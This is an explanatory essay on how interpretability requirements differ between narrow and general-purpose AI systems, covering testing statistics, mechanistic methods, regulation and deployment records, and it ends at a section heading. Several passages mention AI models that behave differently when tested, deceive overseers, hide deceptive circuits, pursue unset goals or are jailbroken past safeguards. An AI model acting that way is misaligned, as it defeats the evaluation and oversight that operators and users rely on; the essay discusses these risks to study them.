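# How interpretability requirements differ between narrow and general-purpose AI systems

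## Narrow systems, general-purpose systems and what it means to interpret them

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how an AI system produces its outputs, and the word also refers to research aimed at this understanding. In ordinary software, a programmer can trace a decision to the code behind it. This is not possible with a neural network, because its developers choose the data and the training procedure, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights whose meaning nobody wrote down. When the system has one job, developers can partly make up for this by testing it on that job. Many AI systems now have no single job, and people disagree about whether the internal workings of such systems need to be better understood before anyone relies on them. Part of the disagreement is about terms, because "general-purpose" and "interpretability requirement"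 can each mean several different things.

### How developers build each kind

A narrow, or task-specific, system is an AI system that developers build and evaluate for one defined task. As Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, developers almost always use supervised learning. Developers collect inputs, label each with the right answer, and adjust the model until it reproduces those answers, hoping it will do as well on new inputs. Typical examples are the chest X-ray classifiers that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. One learned from 76,205 scans with labels for 14 conditions, such as pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A stack of network layers turns each scan into a list of numbers, the model's features.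 A final layer then weights and adds up the features to produce the system's only output, a figure between zero and one for each of the 14 conditions.

A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, including ones it was not specifically trained for. Its core model comes from self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the training data itself rather than from human labels. For a language model, developers hide words in a very large body of text and train the model to fill the gaps, or to predict the next word from the ones before. They specify no other task. To succeed on arbitrary sentences, the model has to form an internal representation of words and their contexts. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's breadth to this representation, which it can use for translation, programming or legal drafting, depending on what the user asks for.

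The European Union's AI Act combines training and use. Its Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into a variety of downstream products. The article mentions self-supervision at scale as a typical origin but does not require it. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI *system* as a product that is built on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 but left both definitions unchanged, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change.

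### Breadth is a matter of degree

Few real systems are completely narrow or completely general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the full range of human cognitive tasks. AlphaGo, which plays one board game, gets G.1. A Waymo driverless car gets G.2 because driving combines related tasks, such as planning a route, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. A chest X-ray classifier would get G.1, or G.2 if each condition it detects counts as a separate task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that could control a browser and call other software, gets G.3 for working across domains that need different kinds of thinking. That model is now old, and the best agents of late 2026 plausibly belong at G.4, which covers most human cognitive domains.

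A language model that a company has fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of examples) for a single job is hard to classify, because its use is narrow but the model it was built from is general-purpose. Wang and colleagues count it as general-purpose because fine-tuning modifies a working model and leaves in place the internal representation that makes many tasks possible. EU practice leans the same way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which hardly any fine-tuning does. So the job and the underlying model can differ in how general they are. A hospital may only ever ask its model for summaries, but the capacity to write computer code remains in the model's weights.

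### Size, autonomy and stakes

A model's size is easy to mistake for breadth, partly because regulators use it as a proxy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) presume that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the guidelines list exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, plays chess or models the weather. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is broad.

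Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human direction. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 software tools available to language models, attributes autonomy to how people configure a system, regardless of its tools. The same language model, with the same breadth, can answer one question at a time in a chat window or carry out a long series of actions from a single prompt when set up as a coding agent.

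Stakes are the harm an error can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel capture part of this with a scale they call efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. They contrast a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. All ratings below run from 0 to 5.

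| System | Generality | Autonomy | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Waymo car | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These judgements by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are not based on measurements, but the pattern is hard to dispute. The driverless car is narrower than either language model, but it is more autonomous and can do more physical damage. An argument that starts from the dangers of a general agent may therefore be about autonomy or stakes rather than generality, in which case it also applies to the car.

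### A ladder of methods

Behavioural evaluation, the easiest way to judge a system, looks only at the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. Glocker and colleagues tested the classifier on 38,240 scans from patients who were not in the training data, and measured how often it detected disease correctly and how often it raised a false alarm. In the notation of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), the evaluator sees a model *f* only through pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)), where *x* comes from a finite test set *D* inside a much larger space of possible inputs *X*. The result supports a claim about *D* and inputs like those in *D*, and any claim about the rest of *X* is extrapolation. With a narrow system the extrapolation is often modest because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the test has an obvious target, the range of inputs has known bounds,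 and another team can repeat the measurement. For a general-purpose model, evaluators choose scenarios to represent broad abilities such as reasoning, and these scenarios are less closely related to any particular real use.

Another approach is to avoid the opaque network altogether and use an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gives the strict version of the test, which he calls simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. Credit scoring is the standard example. The American scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Such a model computes a sum

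*z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

and converts it into a probability of repayment, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Each *x* records a fact about the applicant, for instance whether the number of late payments falls in a certain range, and each *b* is the weight on that fact. Here the explanation is the model itself, so the claim it supports is complete: this is how the system computes every score. It is still only a claim about the computation. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can switch from positive to negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity, so a readable weight need not describe a cause. A sum with thousands of terms would also fail his test, however simple its form.

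When the model is a neural network, feature attribution estimates which parts of an input most influenced a given output. A saliency map for an X-ray classifier colours each pixel according to the gradient, the rate at which the "effusion" score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Colour at the base of the lung, where fluid collects, is reassuring, but colour on a text marker in the corner of the film is a reason to investigate. Barez and colleagues accept such maps as evidence of the input's influence on the output, useful for debugging and auditing, but not as evidence of how the network processes the pixels to produce that output.

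A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers produce for a given input, to detect whether they carry some piece of information. The researcher freezes the network, feeds it scans, records the activations and trains the probe to predict, say, the patient's sex. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports scores for RAD-DINO, an image model for chest X-rays, of 0.90 for age, 0.78 for race and 1.00 for sex, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Such results show that the information is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with shapes and colours. Two tasks can use the same features with different weights, so shape is irrelevant to sorting by colour even though a new classifier could recover shape from those features.

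Researchers have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses a piece of information. Such interventions are the defining feature of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it works on the model's internals and supports its causal claims by changing something there. In the X-ray case, the researcher can erase age and sex from the activations and see whether disease detection gets worse. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) does this for several medical image models, both on all patients and on matched pairs, to separate reliance on demographics from real biological differences between groups. Researchers also need to check the erasure, because it can be incomplete. On one set of eye images, removing the direction that separated patients over 60 from the rest reduced the share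 of variation in age that a probe could recover from 0.65 to 0.19 in one model, and a more thorough method reduced it to zero.

The best-known example in language models concerns stored facts. A researcher corrupts the input so that the model no longer completes a sentence about Paris correctly, then restores the original activations one location at a time and notes where the right answer comes back. This supports the claim that a particular component contributes to a particular behaviour. Other components may produce the same behaviour in a different way, and Barez and colleagues warn that such explanations are often incomplete as well as expensive. They would still use mechanistic analysis for questions that outputs cannot settle, such as whether a model lacks some dangerous ability, because a behavioural test can confirm only that an ability is present.

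### Who needs the understanding

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that nobody should call a system interpretable without saying who will interpret it. They distinguish six roles, which for most purposes reduce to three audiences. When a bank uses a model to assess a loan, the applicant affected by the decision wants to know why the bank refused and what would change the answer. The bank's staff, who operate the system, need to know when to trust a score. Developers and auditors want to know how the model behaves across all applicants and where it fails. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from a safety-assurance programme at the University of York, describes the same split in technical terms. End users need local explanations, which cover single decisions, while developers mostly need global ones, which cover the model's overall logic.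 A saliency map may satisfy a radiologist but be of little use to an auditor, and the reverse would be true of a diagram of internal circuits.

The audiences can also want incompatible things. Tomsett and colleagues observe that a lender may worry that applicants who understand a model too well will game it. Lipton describes how a borrower can do this by requesting a higher credit limit and spending no more, which improves the debt ratio used in the score but not the borrower's ability to repay.

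With general-purpose models, one company trains the model and another builds the product. The first company can study the model's internals but often doesn't know what others will use it for. The second knows the use but may have access only to the model's inputs and outputs, which rules out probes and mechanistic work.

### What "requirement" can mean

Some interpretability requirements are legal duties. A statute or regulator obliges someone to explain a decision, document a model or make its output intelligible to the people who use it, whether or not this makes anyone safer. The EU AI Act treats credit assessment as high-risk, although the July 2026 amendment postponed the duties attached to it, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

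"Requirement" can also mean that without a certain kind of understanding, nobody has good reason to believe that the system is safe enough to use. Ward similarly treats interpretability as one way to provide assurance. According to Lipton, people ask for interpretations when good performance on a test set does not capture what they care about in deployment, either because the real goal is hard to express as a score or because conditions of use differ from those of the test. A requirement of this sort is a claim about evidence, so whether it holds does not depend on whether interpretability is legally required.

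Companies also set rules for themselves. A developer may announce that it will not release a model until it has passed certain checks, which can include examining the model's internals. The developer writes such a rule, usually judges its own compliance and can revise the rule later, unless a law or contract gives it force. The claim that general-purpose systems require deeper interpretability therefore means something different in each sense of "require". The sense concerning justified confidence matters most for deciding whether to deploy a system, because the other two should follow from it.

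### Four systems

The X-ray classifier, like those Glocker and colleagues studied, is a neural network trained on labelled scans to report a fixed list of conditions. It flags suspected findings, and a radiologist reads the film. Its internals are opaque, its task is narrow, and a missed finding can seriously harm a patient.

The credit-scoring model is a logistic regression on a few dozen facts about an applicant's borrowing history. A bank uses its score to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate. The model is as narrow as the classifier and far easier to interpret. Of the four systems, it most often leaves the people it assesses with a decision to contest.

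The third system is a language model that drafts hospital discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient and the family doctor what happened in hospital, which medicines to take and what follow-up to arrange. A vendor has fine-tuned a general-purpose model for this one job, and a clinician checks and signs each draft. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use document summarisation as their example of a task simple enough to check by comparing outputs with human-written versions, and drafting discharge summaries fits that description. But the underlying model can do much more than this job, and a clinician can easily sign a fluent draft that contains a wrong dose.

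The general agent is a language model with internet access, a browser and the ability to run code. Its operator has configured it to pursue a goal over many steps without approval for each. One user asks it to compare insurance policies, and another asks it to repair a piece of software and install the result. It reads pages that strangers wrote, and some of its actions, such as sending a message or making a payment, cannot be undone. Nobody has a complete list of the tasks it will be given, so evaluators cannot draw a test set from one.

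## Arguments that general-purpose systems need deeper understanding, and arguments that they do not

Evaluators cannot draw a representative test set for the general agent, and the case for understanding such systems more deeply starts from that gap. It rests on four claims, each of which evidence could overturn:

1. When people cannot fully specify what they want from a system, good test scores are not enough to justify relying on it.
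2. General-purpose systems are harder than narrow ones to specify, and harder to test under conditions that resemble use.
3. The failures that tests miss are serious enough to matter.
4. Examining a model's internals would reveal some of those failures.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to ask for more interpretability from a general-purpose system than from a narrow one. Critics mostly agree that tests have gaps but doubt that looking inside the model is the right way to fill them.

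### Incomplete problems

The first claim comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They say a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use, so that they trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance is high-stakes and no person approves each output, so its exemption must rest on the record of validation.

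Outside these exemptions, they trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, meaning that the formal statement of the problem omits something people care about. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position that combines several sensors is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the error and reason about it. When the problem is incomplete, the size of the error is unknown. For example, a clinical system might control cholesterol very well while ignoring whether patients will keep to the treatment. Collecting more data of the same kind would not expose the fault, because the system's score doesn't measure adherence. A doctor who could see the reasons for a recommendation might notice that adherence was not among them.

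Doshi-Velez and Kim do not tie any of this to breadth. Several of their examples are narrow, such as a credit-scoring system with hidden confounding factors that make it discriminatory. They do suggest that incompleteness comes in degrees, and illustrate this with driverless cars. Someone may want to check a definite list of scenarios, such as sensor inputs that would send the car 10 centimetres off the road. Or they may want assurance of a general property, safe urban driving, without a full list of scenarios or criteria. Incompleteness is worse for the general agent than in either case, because the meaning of "safe" changes between tasks such as comparing insurance policies and installing software.

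Incompleteness is a reason to want evidence beyond test scores, but it does not show that the evidence has to come from inside the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanations one of the ways to make gaps visible, which leaves room for others, such as field trials, complaints and incident reports.

### What a clean test record is worth

The second claim is that generality makes tests less informative, because an evaluation of a general-purpose model lacks the clear target, known scope and reproducibility that an evaluation of a narrow system can have. Wang and colleagues argue that fixing the task does not fully restore these qualities, because prompting, fine-tuning and other adaptations can make the same model behave quite differently on what looks like the same job. A result for the model may therefore not apply to the product. They also describe a "framing trap", the mistake of judging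 a system apart from the people and organisations around it, which they consider largely unavoidable when evaluating the underlying model alone. Their example is California's S.B. 1047, a vetoed bill that would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, although the harm depends partly on who uses the model and how.

Much of their evidence is other researchers' observations that benchmark tasks seldom resemble real ones. A more direct test would compare how well scores before release predict failures after release in narrow and general-purpose systems.

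The value of a clean test record can be worked out with some simple probability. Suppose a system fails on each input with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

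If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, evaluators can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, that rate would still allow up to about 300,000 failures. If one prompt in a million triggers a certain behaviour, the chance that 10,000 tests miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. In a billion uses, the behaviour will appear about 1,000 times.

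| Tests passed without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this allows in a billion uses | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 | 37% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | 5% |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 | practically zero |

This problem does not depend on generality, because any narrow system in mass use has it too. If an error never occurred in the X-ray classifier's 38,240 test scans, its true rate could still be as high as about 8 in 100,000, even if every scan counted as an independent test. At that rate, the classifier would make nearly 800 such errors in a national programme that read ten million scans.

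The difference lies in an assumption behind the formula, that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A hospital can come close by taking a random sample of last year's scans, at least until it changes its scanners or its patients change. For the general agent no such sample exists before release, partly because users invent new tasks once they find out what the system can do. Suppose the tests represent only a share *c* of eventual use. In the worst case the system fails every time on the rest, and the limit on its overall failure rate becomes

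*c* × 3/*n* + (1 − *c*)

With 10,000 failure-free tests that represent 99.9% of use, this comes to about 13 in 10,000, and 10 of those 13 come from the 0.1% of use that nobody tested. Running a hundred times as many tests would reduce the part from tested use to 3 in a million but leave the part from untested use at 1 in 1,000.

That worst case is too pessimistic, since models do generalise. But test results alone cannot justify the belief that a model will treat unfamiliar tasks as it treated the tested ones. Knowing how the model works is one possible source of further evidence. The formula also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true if it can tell the two apart.

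Treating early use as a test is a cheaper way to solve part of this problem, because it samples the tasks people actually bring to the system. If a company released a system gradually and watched the first three million uses closely, it would have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million behaviour at least once, provided the early users resembled the later ones. This works when people notice a failure and can tolerate the harm, as with a poor insurance comparison that somebody checks. It is less suitable when a single failure could do serious harm, such as a large payment to a fraudster.

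### What looking inside could add

Tests cannot prove that a model lacks an ability or show how it reaches its answers. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs on a test may compute them differently, one through a robust method and the other through a shortcut that fails when conditions change. An evaluator who sees only the outputs cannot tell which model uses the shortcut until it fails.

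Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that developers set the conditions of training but do not design the mechanisms that result, so they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour and therefore struggle to rule it out. One of his examples is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. At present, the only way to know that a jailbreak exists is to find it. The arithmetic above seems too optimistic, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. Someone who finds the one prompt in a million that works can reuse it and share it. Deception is even harder to test for. Amodei compares relying on a model's outputs to detect it with asking someone whether they are a terrorist, since a deceptive model may give false answers.

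He expects future systems to be central to the economy and national security and to have great autonomy, and he finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work. Moving from "we cannot rule this out" to "this is unacceptable" requires a judgement about how much risk to bear. People often accept risks they cannot rule out, so his conclusion depends on the stakes being as high as he says. His standard is also low, since partial understanding would be enough to end total ignorance. His policy proposals are similarly modest. He opposes a legal duty to inspect models for now, because it is unclear what a law should require, and would only make companies disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability. He also has a commercial interest, and says openly that Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it an advantage where customers need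 explanations.

The fourth claim, that inspection would find what tests miss, faces a problem similar to that of testing, because inspection does not straightforwardly prove absence either. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no "deception circuit", meaning no set of internal components that produces deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. Even careful analyses get revised. Barez and colleagues describe how one group explained the algorithm that small networks learn for a type of algebra problem, a second group found the explanation incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete.

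It can still be worth more than testing against very rare behaviour. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful behaviour which one prompt in a million triggers. After 10,000 clean tests, Bayes' rule lowers their estimate only to 9.9%. Suppose instead that they use an inspection method with a 30% chance of finding the mechanism if it is there. If *q* is the initial estimate and *d* the chance of detection, a clean result lowers the estimate to

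*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

or 7.2% in this case. A method with a 95% chance of detection would bring it down to about 0.6%. These inputs are invented, and examining 30% of a model's computations does not amount to a 30% chance of detection. Still, a mediocre inspection can tell evaluators more than 10,000 tests can, while only a very good one would justify much confidence. How good the methods are is therefore the main thing to find out.

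### Permission for a use

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) accept that mechanistic evidence can make deployment safer, which they call the open-box principle. The fallacy, in their terms, is to make such evidence the deciding condition for deployment. They argue that inspection is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently. If a model writes a mathematical proof and a proof-checking program accepts it, nobody needs to know how the model found it. They also argue that inspection is insufficient, because a bank could understand its credit-scoring formula completely and still apply it to people it was never meant for, without monitoring the results or allowing appeals.

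They would grant permission for a particular use, with a named organisation responsible for it, monitoring after release, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Their main empirical reason is that a model's ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In a field experiment they cite, management consultants who used AI did better than those without it on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer on one complex task beyond the AI's abilities. Permission for the model as a whole would be too generous for some tasks and too strict for others, however well anyone understood its internals.

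They also cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well a model's internals registered hazards and how well its answers reflected them, and infer that understanding a model does not make it controllable. That seems right about repairing models, but it is a weaker argument against inspecting them, because an evaluator would want to know about a hazard that the answers omit.

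Wang and colleagues also favour regulating uses, although they start from the same weakness in testing that makes others want to examine the model's internals. In their view, the many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common beyond features such as training compute, so rules aimed at these models end up relying on those features, which are poor guides to harm.

This approach works well for the model that drafts discharge summaries. A hospital can test drafts from its own wards, have clinicians mark the errors, and keep counting errors after launch. The model's unused ability to write code matters little if its only output is text that a clinician reads and signs. The hospital has little need to require a complete account of the model's internals before using it.

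The general agent is a harder case because its use has no boundary. Konrad and colleagues reply that general-purpose training does not bring general-purpose permission, and that authority belongs to whoever deploys the system in a specific context. An operator can follow this by restricting the agent to certain tasks, though the agent then loses much of its appeal. The operator can also leave the tasks open and restrict actions, for example by letting the agent make payments only below a set amount and install software only with approval. Evaluators would then have fewer harms to check, even without a list of tasks. This helps less when the harm comes through words, because an agent that can only write messages can still deceive people or give them dangerous instructions.

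If the operator does neither, the rules that Konrad and colleagues propose point towards refusal. Where nobody has a plausible way to check the outputs, they would not permit autonomous use with serious consequences, and would allow the system only to support decisions by a named person. "Authorise the use" is therefore still defensible against the objection, but only if it excludes the open-ended agent in its present form. Advocates of deeper understanding could accept that exclusion, but the two sides would still disagree about whether inspection could ever help to lift it.

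Permission for each use has another weakness because many uses share one model. Suppose 500 companies build on the model and each runs 10,000 tests. A flaw triggered by one prompt in a million has a 1% chance of appearing in any one company's tests, but a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once in the five million tests they run together. Someone would still have to collect the results and recognise a single strange output as a sign of a wider problem. No company checking its own use has that job, so the model itself also needs an evaluator.

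Both groups partly accept this. Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that it is necessary wherever it provides the only reliable signal. Wang and colleagues would allow regulation by technical properties as a last resort, on three conditions: regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. They reason that penalties after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible damage. Amodei worries about these same cases, so the two sides disagree more about how likely such cases are than about principle.

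To take the place of understanding, monitoring also has to be carried out in practice. Konrad and colleagues report that a review of 692 AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found a prospective study of performance after release for only 62 of them, or 9%.

### People are opaque too

Societies license surgeons without any theory of how their brains work. Konrad and colleagues use this example to argue that institutions can govern expertise they do not understand, through exams, supervised practice, liability and the power to revoke a licence. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, had earlier used the comparison with humans to accuse critics of a double standard. They discuss tools that help to decide bail, parole and loans, among other things. People who make these decisions can give reasons, but those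 reasons do not record the mental process behind the decision. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds and later give a respectable rationale, perhaps sincerely.

Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physical make-up, by design, and by beliefs and desires to decide what kind of explanation to ask for. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her decision, and a list of her brain states would not help anyone who asked. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to resemble explanations by beliefs and desires. They support a right to explanation, and object only to treating an account of a machine's "innards" as the ideal. They worry that regulators will keep out tools that would make better decisions than people do. A House of Lords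 committee proposed something close to this in 2018, when it wanted to delay the use of systems such as deep neural networks where they could substantially affect someone's life, until they could give a full and satisfactory explanation.

As Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues have some evidence that the double standard comes from a mistaken belief that we understand how other people make decisions.

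The double-standard argument is strongest for people affected by a decision, such as a refused borrower. An engineer who wants to know why a device malfunctions needs a design-level explanation if the fault is in the design. Developers and auditors of AI systems are often in the engineer's position. The argument therefore limits what explanations applicants and patients should expect, but is much less relevant to the evidence an evaluator needs before release.

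Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that AI may be as transparent as people but still defends a stricter standard for AI. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person. We can't say exactly how a judge reaches a sentence, but we have long experience of how people behave, including their predictable prejudices. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and may fail in new ways, including new forms of discrimination that are harder to spot. He adds that if new kinds of human appeared as quickly, with processes as indifferent to human concerns as AI's may be, we should not entrust our decisions to them either.

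This answers the charge of inconsistency well, but it does not establish that inspection is the remedy. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if people had watched one kind of opaque AI for a long time and found it predictable. A narrow system that has run for years on a steady task might nearly meet this condition. A general-purpose model whose developer replaces it after a few months has no time to build such a record.

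Copying further complicates the comparison with human experts. Suppose each of 1,000 surgeons has an independent 1% chance of having some dangerous habit. About ten of them will have it, and their colleagues may notice. Now suppose a single model has a 1% chance of the same flaw and runs in 1,000 hospitals. The expected number of flawed copies is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none has the flaw and a 1% chance that all of them do. If they all do, a hospital that asks another for a second opinion will get the same mistake. But copying also makes some kinds of oversight easier than they are for a medical board. Evaluators can test one copy 10,000 times and apply the results to every identical copy, and the developer can correct or withdraw all of them at once. Copying therefore strengthens the case for examining the shared model thoroughly before release, by whatever method works,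 and makes doing so far cheaper per patient.

A more awkward problem for the surgeon example is that models' abilities are uneven, as Konrad and colleagues themselves stress. An exam can cover only a small part of a surgeon's work, but examiners extrapolate from it because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can describe a difficult operation can be trusted to tell a left leg from a right one. A similar exam is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform on untested tasks, because its ability can collapse between neighbouring ones. Konrad and colleagues can answer that this is why they want permission to cover only narrow uses. That answer holds for the discharge summaries, where hospitals can test the whole job, but it doesn't support licensing a general agent the way one licenses a general practitioner.

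### Understanding as a means to prediction

For safety, understanding a system's mechanism matters only as far as it helps people predict what the system will do. Engineers trust bridges and aircraft partly because they understand the physics well enough to calculate what will happen in untested conditions. If long experience gave equally good predictions, not knowing the mechanism would matter little. Tight control over a system's circumstances can also substitute for understanding, because the system only has to behave well on inputs it will actually receive. A narrow system has much of this control built in, as with an X-ray classifier that receives X-rays and returns numbers.

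However, even complete mechanistic knowledge might not let people predict what a system will do. An agent that plans better than its overseers could choose an option none of them had considered, even if they could inspect every step of its computation. Coarse predictions may still be enough. Nobody can predict each move of a strong chess program, but someone who knows roughly how it evaluates positions can predict that it will win. For a general agent, it would be useful to know whether it pursues a goal its operator did not set, even if nobody could predict its next action.

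A fair test of the fourth claim would be to give two teams the same model, one with access to its internals and the other with only its inputs and outputs, and ask both to forecast its behaviour on tasks unlike those already tested. If the first team does no better for the same effort, its methods have not been shown to help in deciding whether to deploy the model, though they may still have scientific value.

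Barez and colleagues, whose survey is sympathetic to mechanistic interpretability, leave open whether anyone would still need it if other methods could guarantee a system's safety. They expect it to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural evaluation misses. But they warn against requiring complete understanding before release, because it may be unattainable and waiting for it would delay useful applications and the experience gained from using them. They would generally let developers deploy systems that meet well-defined practical thresholds, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains.

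### Breadth, stakes or autonomy

Much of the argument for deeper understanding seems to concern what general-purpose systems are allowed to do. High stakes combined with autonomy do not always call for deeper understanding, and neither does breadth alone. Aircraft collision avoidance is autonomous and lives depend on it, yet Doshi-Velez and Kim excuse it from explanation because the problem is narrow and well validated. A general-purpose model that writes children's stories is very broad, but a parent who reads each story first can spot an unsuitable passage.

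An autonomous system has more chances to fail because it takes many actions before anyone checks its work. If an agent goes wrong on one action in 10,000 and takes 200 actions per task, about 2% of its tasks will contain a failure. A person who reviewed each action might catch most of these failures. The same is true of a driverless car, which makes many decisions on every trip. The reasons Amodei gives, autonomy and a central place in the economy and national security, would also apply to a narrow system that ran a national electricity grid.

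Breadth makes its own contribution in two ways. It brings high-stakes uses along with the harmless ones, since the model that writes the children's story may also be able to explain how to grow a pathogen. Wang and colleagues note the concern that general-purpose models could lower the informational barriers to biological and chemical weapons. A company can limit who has access to such a model, or filter what it produces, but it cannot easily release only the part that writes stories. The other contribution is to the uncertainty about failure rates. The expected harm from a system is roughly

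number of unchecked actions × failure rate per action × cost of a failure

Greater autonomy means more unchecked actions, and higher stakes mean more harm from each failure. Breadth makes the failure rate hard to estimate, because tests no longer represent how the system is used. An unknown failure rate is a minor concern when autonomy and stakes are both low, but becomes a serious one when both are high.

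On this account, the need for understanding depends more on how a model is deployed than on what type of model it is. The discharge-summary system should need less inspection than a general agent built on the same weights, because the hospital can test it on the job it does. A narrow system should have the same problem as a general one whenever its tests stop representing its use, as when an X-ray classifier moves to a hospital with different scanners and patients.

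## How opaque narrow systems have performed and failed in use

Weather services, car companies and hospitals have relied on opaque narrow systems long enough to test the claim that such systems can safely stay opaque, and the record is mixed. Success has depended more on whether people could quickly and reliably tell when the system was wrong than on how narrow the task was.

### Outcomes in place of explanation

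Hurricane forecasting is close to ideal for judging an opaque system by its results, because each forecast gives a place and a time that can be checked within days. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). On average, that model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that, up to 6 September, it predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

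Forecasters could learn this without knowing how the network arrives at a storm track, because they can score every forecast against the storm itself. A person still issues the official forecast, so someone who can recognise a bizarre prediction sees it first. But the small number of storms limits the evidence from scoring. Lowry's comparison stops just before the usual peak of the Atlantic season, and even a full season gives little information about a kind of storm that occurs once in a decade.

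Driverless cars provide far more data on outcomes. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, as Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Konrad and colleagues class crash statistics as an empirical verifier, a check based on observation that gives probabilities instead of proof. The result depends on which human drivers count as comparable, but even a substantial adjustment would not close a gap this large. The evidence on deaths is weaker. The American road death rate is roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance, too few for a firm comparison.

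A good average can also hide poor performance in situations that make up a small share of the miles. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

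Field monitoring exposed this failure only after cars had driven into the closure. The state could then respond by withdrawing permission for one type of road. An explanation of how the software represents closed roads might have given earlier warning, but nobody has shown that one was available.

### Proof without interpretation

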